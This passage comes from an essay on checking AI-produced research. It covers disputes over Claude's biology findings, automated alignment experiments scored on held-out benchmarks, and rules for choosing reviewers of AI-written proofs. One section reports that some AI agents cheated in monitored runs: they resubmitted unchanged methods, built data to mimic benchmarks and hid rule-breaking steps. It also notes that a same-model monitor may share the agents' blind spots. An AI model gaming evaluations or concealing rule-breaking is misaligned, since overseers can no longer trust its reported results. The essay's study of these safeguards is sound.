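Mestre had also shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic denied that Claude was trained on users' conversations or that its biologists could read them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed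 out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. The scientists had given the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, but their report didn't include the exact prompts.

Only someone with access to Anthropic's prompts, logs and training records could determine whether Claude learned from Mestre's work, as in the argument over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. A biologist could not tell by studying the enzymes. The answer also affects how much Mestre's work supports Anthropic's. If Claude learned nothing from him, two groups found the same repeats independently, which is good evidence that the pattern is real. If Claude did learn from him, the agents' search adds much less, although the *E. coli* experiment is still evidence.

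Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious claim, writing that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. By late October, Anthropic was describing ART as a system "whose function is still unknown".

Anthropic's next biological result had stronger experimental support. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms *vaults*, barrel-shaped particles found in animal cells. It found candidates in bacteria and in viruses that infect them. The scientists put the candidates' genes into *E. coli* and were able to purify protein from fifteen of them. Seven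 of these proteins assembled into vault-like particles and eight did not, so the experiment could evidently show that a prediction was wrong.

Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas wasn't surprised by the search result, since earlier work had pointed the same way, and thought the real advance was the experimental confirmation. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults, found the work exciting, but he had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier. Nobody had yet peer-reviewed the work, and the account of the experiments came from Anthropic. In another project, Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Outsiders have more reason to trust those laboratories' results than they would the same results from Anthropic's laboratory.

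### When a test replaces the judge

Some research questions allow people to agree on a test before anyone has an answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used this approach for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller models, such as deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. No expert graded the agents' ideas. A separate program tested each retrained model on three to five benchmarks, and calculated for each benchmark how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

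```
improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
```

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark would get 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The program then combined the values for each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

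An agent that can see its scores may still learn to raise them without correcting the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore used a *held-out test* for each fault, another benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the original model on the hidden one.

They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to study further. This selection partly explained a good score on the benchmark, so they ran a fresh test with Petri, a program that audits a model through simulated conversations. The chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every fault and length of conversation.

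These precautions were necessary. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. The monitor that read the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots, but the hidden benchmark didn't depend on the monitor's judgement.

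Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

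Experts still decided what to measure. If a benchmark for deception rewarded models for sounding frank, an agent could raise the score without making the model honest, and a second benchmark built on the same idea might not reveal the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that are too vague to score this way and hard for people to supervise. Such work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident.

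### Replication, held-out tests and specialist readers

If a claim is about how the world behaves and the experiment is affordable, replication is usually a better check than another reading of the paper. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* describes a project that repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a positive result, but only 36% of the replications did. Referees had read all of these papers before publication, but they could not have learned which results would recur from reading alone, however careful.

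One replication is rarely decisive. Suppose half of the claims in a field are true, and a replication succeeds 80% of the time when a claim is true and 5% when it is false. A success raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 94%, and a failure lowers it to 17%. Results can also depend on who runs the experiment. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams repeated a study of hearing, and the strongest and weakest results differed so much that the two teams behind them, each working alone, might have reached opposite conclusions.

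A held-out test takes less work and can cover thousands of AI-produced results, but it suits prediction questions, where people agree on what counts as success and can keep the answers hidden. For example, a hospital could take a program that predicts which patients will go home within a week and test it on next year's patients. The same test could not establish that a blood-pressure drug speeds recovery. Doctors may keep giving the drug mainly to younger patients, and a program that wrongly credits the drug for their faster recovery would still predict correctly.

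Repeating the drug study in another hospital could reproduce the same mistake. A doctor or statistician might find it in an afternoon by asking which patients had received the drug, and could then propose a randomised trial. A specialist's reading is also the better way to check whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as Nguyen's did, or whether other researchers have already made the discovery. But a specialist's opinion is a poor substitute for new data in checking the size of an effect or the value of a prediction, since even the 29 teams that analysed the red-card data couldn't agree.

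## Standards for choosing checkers

There are few written rules for choosing the specialist who checks a proof or an analysis. Most of the rules that exist are about authors and mention checkers only briefly.

### Rules already in force

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) applies to the million-dollar prizes for problems such as the Riemann Hypothesis. The institute's summary page, *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, still listed these rules as current in November 2026. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The first requirement of competence applies to the editors who choose the referee. The publication must name its editors, and at least one of them must know the world's mathematicians well enough to find an appropriate referee.

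After at least two years, the institute judges whether mathematicians generally accept the solution. It may consider how many independent researchers have discussed it in articles and at conferences, and how good those discussions were. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed examination, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area of the problem. The rules don't define an expert or mention conflicts of interest on the committee. The committee's deliberations, including what it checked, stay private for 50 years unless the institute's directors and scientific advisers agree to release them, and the author receives no explanation.

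The institute may relax its conditions on the publication if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. This exception could help a proof that exists mainly as code, but the two-year wait and the need for general acceptance would remain.

Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which tells reviewers to take on only papers they have the expertise to assess and to declare competing interests. It also advises them to decline if they work at the same institution as an author or have recently collaborated with one. Under these rules, reviewers judge their own competence. The knot specialist who approved a flawed proof about fluids could have followed them sincerely, since she didn't know what expertise she lacked.

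The preprint archive arXiv requires less. An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough for first-time authors, but since 21 January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The archive made the change to reduce fraudulent submissions. Endorsers don't have to verify the paper. The archive encourages authors to ask someone they know personally, which is a sensible way to keep out impostors but would be a poor way to choose a referee.

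Mathlib's volunteers come closest to basing a checker's authority on past checking. According to the mathlib community's *Pull Request Review Guide*, anyone may review a proposed addition to the library, but only a maintainer can accept it. Experienced members called reviewers can recommend an addition to the maintainers for a final look. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers in August 2026. A history of helpful reviews is a key criterion for joining either group. Newcomers can usefully comment on style and documentation, but judging whether a definition suits the rest of the library generally takes several months of experience. Although nobody counts what a candidate missed, the reviews are public, so existing members can see what the candidate noticed.

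Separate ranks also make it easier to admit people. When 25 maintainers were responsible for everything from user accounts to reviewing, Commelin (2022) wrote that this made adding another "an unnecessarily weighty decision".

Sixteen scholars, including Jarod Alper and Michael Barany, drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It makes human authors responsible for the correctness and citations of their papers, however much a machine contributed. The declaration says reviewers should follow the publisher's AI policy, disclose how they used AI, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation. It also urges professional societies to prepare to get involved when someone claims a major result by unconventional means, but it contains no test of a reviewer's competence. The European Mathematical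 Society's statement on Navier–Stokes raises questions about credit and calls outsiders' inability to use OpenAI's model a "major problem." It sets no requirements for checkers.

### Matching people to questions

None of these rules requires the person choosing checkers to write down what each checker should find out. Doing so would widen the choice of people, because many questions about a long proof can be answered without understanding all of it. Terence Tao, quoted on John D. Cook's blog, describes how this works when people formalise a proof in Lean from a detailed written plan. Mathematicians who understand the whole argument can work on the plan without knowing Lean, while Lean experts handle technical problems without knowing the subject. Rothgang describes one such project, on a theorem by Lennart Carleson about waves, which had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or people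 from other fields.

Dividing the checking among experts can leave something unchecked. A geometer may assume that the Lean expert has examined an unusual definition, while the Lean expert assumes that the geometer has. Someone therefore has to keep a list of the questions the checkers need to answer and notice which ones remain unanswered. That person needs to know the field well but doesn't have to be able to check the proof.

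### Tests instead of titles

In Callaham and Tercier's study of medical reviewers, academic rank did not predict better reviews. A short test might be a better predictor. Suppose half of the candidates miss 10% of flawed proofs and the other half miss 70%, so the average miss rate is 40%. An organiser gives each candidate three proofs with planted errors, mixed with some sound ones, and appoints only those who catch all three errors and accept the sound ones. If everyone recognises the sound proofs, about 73% of the first group and 3% of the second would pass. The average miss rate among those appointed would be about 12%.

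The test works well here because the two groups are so different. It would be much worse at telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, since about half of the people with the higher rate would also pass. Realistic errors are also hard to invent. First Proof's rejected solutions contain real mistakes by AI systems, which specialists have already located, but candidates may have read the published reports. An organiser would need solutions that nobody outside had seen.

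Eminent specialists may also refuse to sit a test. If only four people in the world can follow an argument, rejecting one of them over an unlucky score would be a serious loss. Testing therefore seems most useful for work that many people could do, such as comparing formal statements with prose or looking for errors in a data analysis. For a very narrow subject, asking candidates for detailed notes on a proof they have already checked may be better.

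### Independence and confidentiality

An AI company shouldn't choose or pay the people who check its own results, because checkers who want more work have a reason to please it. AGMAI's proposal to let nonprofit institutions distribute AI companies' money would reduce this incentive. The Leiden Declaration goes further and calls for public research laboratories that are administratively and financially independent of industry.

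Companies employ or work with many of the people who know most about AI-written proofs, so excluding all of them could leave a panel that is independent but can't do the job. If no neutral expert is available, it may be best to appoint two people with opposite interests and publish both reports. A mathematician who works for a rival company has a reason to find a mistake, so her approval would be stronger evidence than approval from the author's colleague. Her rejection would be weaker evidence, unless she names a step that others can examine.

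Confidentiality terms make a checker's silence hard to interpret. A specialist whom the company doesn't quote may have found a gap or just been busy. A checker who can speak freely can correct a misleading announcement. But journals keep referees' names secret so that a young mathematician can reject a famous professor's paper without fear, and authors may reasonably want to protect unpublished ideas.

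A fair agreement could require checkers to keep a manuscript private until a fixed date but leave them free to publish their verdict after that. It should also let them disclose that they stopped early or that the company refused them something they needed. The Clay Institute keeps its committee's work secret for 50 years. This may protect the committee from pressure, but until then mathematicians who want to build on a prize-winning proof can't learn from that work.

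### What to report

A checker's report should state which parts of the work she examined, how she examined them, and what she left out. The certificate for the Riemann proof did much of this by naming the tools used to compare its statement and check its proof. Lean reports also need to give the software version. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), in a review of Hartnett's book about Lean, notes that until the software's development stabilised, a theorem formalised in one version might stop working in the next. Without the version, someone repeating an old check may get a failure that has nothing to do with the mathematics.

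New registries encourage people to keep such records. Tao announced one, Palomar, on his blog, What's new, because non-experts found it hard to tell whether Lean code proves what its authors claim. Its template, which Reservoir publishes, has fields for how much of the work was automated and who has reviewed it. The template rejects the default answers, so authors can't leave them unchanged by accident. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) proposed a similar registry in which experts would confirm that the formal statements match the literature.

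Two collections can both describe their contents as "reviewed" after very different checks. Human experts review additions to Mathlib, while another collection, Lean Pool, relies on automatic style checks and the judgement of AI models so that it can grow faster, according to its page on Reservoir.

Some referees will refuse to write detailed reports because they take time. Such reports can also be wrong, as was the mathematician's account of how she read, which didn't match her eye movements. Even so, a brief report such as "I read chapters 2 and 5 and tested Lemma 5.3 on two examples" is more useful than "the proof appears to be correct".

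### Working separately

Checkers who write their verdicts before talking to one another are less likely to repeat one person's mistake. But if time is limited, having every checker read everything may not catch more errors. Suppose a long proof has one fatal error, and two checkers have a month each. If each reads half of the proof slowly and misses 20% of the errors in her half, the error has a 20% chance of surviving. If both read the whole proof at twice the speed, each might miss the error 45% of the time. Even if their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is still about 20%.

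If two checkers trained under the same adviser and overlook the same things, having both read the whole proof would be worse than dividing it between them. But dividing it could miss a mistake in how one half uses a result from the other. A sensible compromise is for both to read the hardest part and divide the rest. They should eventually compare notes, because one may be able to explain a step that the other rejected.

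### Release before or after review

If a company publishes a proof before anyone has reviewed it, any specialist can start looking for errors immediately. Some mathematicians already release formal proofs before peer review. Rothgang lists two results, from 2022 and 2023, that people formalised before the referees had reported, and a third that Tao and others formalised in three weeks, before submitting their paper. A referee who receives such a paper still has to review the definitions, but can otherwise concentrate on its importance, methods and presentation.

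The Yang–Mills committee at first preferred to check a result before releasing it, so that readers would learn of its defects along with the result. The reason to wait would be even stronger if a result might help people break encryption.

Such a delay is easier to defend if the company also postpones its announcement and an outside body sets the release date. The Leiden Declaration objects to announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them, and holds that such announcements can't replace peer review. But journal review can take years, so requiring it before any release would be too strict. There is little reason to wait if Mathlib already contains the formal statement, as it did for the Riemann Hypothesis. If the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, a few weeks of checking could keep many readers from misunderstanding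 it.

### Appointed panels and open checking

An appointed panel must examine work that nobody would otherwise choose to read. People know whom to ask about its verdict and whom to blame if the panel was careless. But whoever appoints the panel can choose members likely to give the answer they want, and a panel of five may lack a skill that an unknown graduate student has.

Open checking avoids this problem by letting anyone take part. It worked well for the Riemann proof, which was famous and for which software could do most of the checking. It is less reliable for a large collection of ordinary results. If volunteers did 1,444 close readings of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, an average of two each, and picked manuscripts at random, about 98 would still have no reader. In practice the number would be higher, because more people would choose the famous problems.

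Mathlib and the Clay Institute both combine open review with appointed checkers. Anyone may comment on an addition to Mathlib before an appointed maintainer decides, and mathematicians get two years to challenge a proposed prize solution before the institute appoints its committee. The same order would suit important AI results. A professional society could invite everyone to examine the work, keep a public list of what they had checked, and appoint people to check the rest. It would then choose checkers knowing which skills were missing, which is easier than guessing beforehand. This takes longer than appointing a panel at the start, and societies would need to pay for the work that volunteers avoid.

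### Learning to check when machines do the proving

Most mathematicians learn to check proofs by writing their own. A student who has spent a month trying to prove a false lemma is more likely to distrust a similar one in someone else's paper. If AI systems prove most new lemmas, fewer students will get this experience, and there may be few people to replace today's checkers. The Leiden Declaration warns that the changes AI brings often affect students and early-career mathematicians most.

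Students already spend years proving theorems that others proved long ago, and they could continue to do so. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalising a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced its own formalisation with AI. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and redid the work, still with help from AI. Rewriting machine-generated proofs in this way could train people to check them. It is less clear who would pay a young mathematician to do it, since universities usually reward new theorems.

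Mathlib's organisers have begun to teach reviewing. *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026* (Hannah and Rida, 2026) describes the first course, which lasted four days in Stockholm in the spring. The participants, mostly graduate students, reviewed real additions to the library, and experienced reviewers then commented on their reviews. Rida had been reviewing for two years but had struggled to suggest more than small style changes. Hannah was nervous about criticising people with more experience. She found it easier to phrase her doubts as questions, and both she and Rida became more confident.

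Confident reviewers are not necessarily accurate, and short courses for medical reviewers brought little benefit. But Hannah and Rida kept reviewing the same additions after they went home and could see what happened to those additions. Rothgang says the next course will take place in January 2027. Its organisers could test whether it works by planting errors in some definitions and checking how many the participants find before and after the course.

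AI systems could also help train checkers by producing flawed proofs for practice. A student could look for the error, get the answer immediately and try another. This would be most useful for familiar kinds of mistake. A student who practised only on planted errors might still miss a new kind, so she would also need to practise on real proofs alongside an experienced checker.

The shortage of checkers may worsen before training can relieve it. Rothgang warns that AI-generated contributions from people who don't understand them could burn out Mathlib's reviewers and maintainers. Time spent rejecting careless submissions also leaves reviewers less time to teach beginners how to review.

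### Staffing a 300-page proof

In a hypothetical case, a company called Halden claims its AI system has proved the Marlow conjecture, which describes how heat spreads on curved spaces. Halden has released a 300-page paper and half a million lines of Lean. The formal statement depends on 2,400 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. A mathematical society asks Lindqvist, a geometer and former journal editor with no connection to Halden, to organise the checking.

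| Role | Question to answer | Knowledge needed | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator (Lindqvist) | Who will check each part, and what is still unchecked? | The field and its people | 10 |
| Two statement checkers | Do the definitions and the formal statement express the conjecture? | Geometry and Lean | 10 |
| One operator | Does the code compile, and do independent checkers accept it? | Large Lean projects | 3 |
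| Two readers | Is the written argument sound, and does the code follow it? | Estimates for heat on curved spaces | 34 |
| One literature checker | Whose ideas does the proof use? | The history of the conjecture | 5 |

At one line a minute, each statement checker needs about five days. Many people know enough geometry and Lean to apply, so Lindqvist gives the candidates six short formal statements, three of which contain planted faults such as a forgotten zero. She appoints two people who find all three faults and accept the three correct statements. The operator doesn't need to know geometry, but has to publish a log with the version of every program.

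The readers are harder to find because Lindqvist can identify only four people who understand the central estimate. One works for Halden, one advises a rival company, and the other two are a professor and her former student. Lindqvist lets the Halden employee answer questions but not vouch for the proof. The professor and her former student would probably overlook the same things, so Lindqvist appoints only the professor, along with the rival's adviser, whose interest she discloses. Both read the 40 pages containing the central estimate and split the other 260 evenly, so each needs 17 days at ten pages a day. The former student writes an explanation of the central estimate for other mathematicians, and the professor reviews it after submitting her own report.

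Lindqvist starts with the operator and the statement checkers, because their work takes less time and could change what the readers have to do. The code compiles and every checker accepts it. But one of the statement checkers notices that the definitions cover only finite spaces, while Halden's paper also claims the result for infinite ones. If Halden narrows its claim, the formal proof establishes it, and the readers need only explain the argument and compare it with the code. If Halden keeps the broader claim, the infinite case depends entirely on the written proof. Lindqvist would then want more than two readers, and may have to ask the former student after all.

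Halden narrows its claim. The literature checker finds that the central estimate adapts a method from an uncited 2011 paper, and Halden adds the reference. The published report names everyone who took part and states that the formal theorem covers finite spaces only. It also states that two people read the central estimate separately, that each of the other pages had one reader, and that nobody compared chapter 6 with the code. No one saw Halden's prompts or logs, so the report leaves open whether its AI system had read the 2011 paper or found the method independently.
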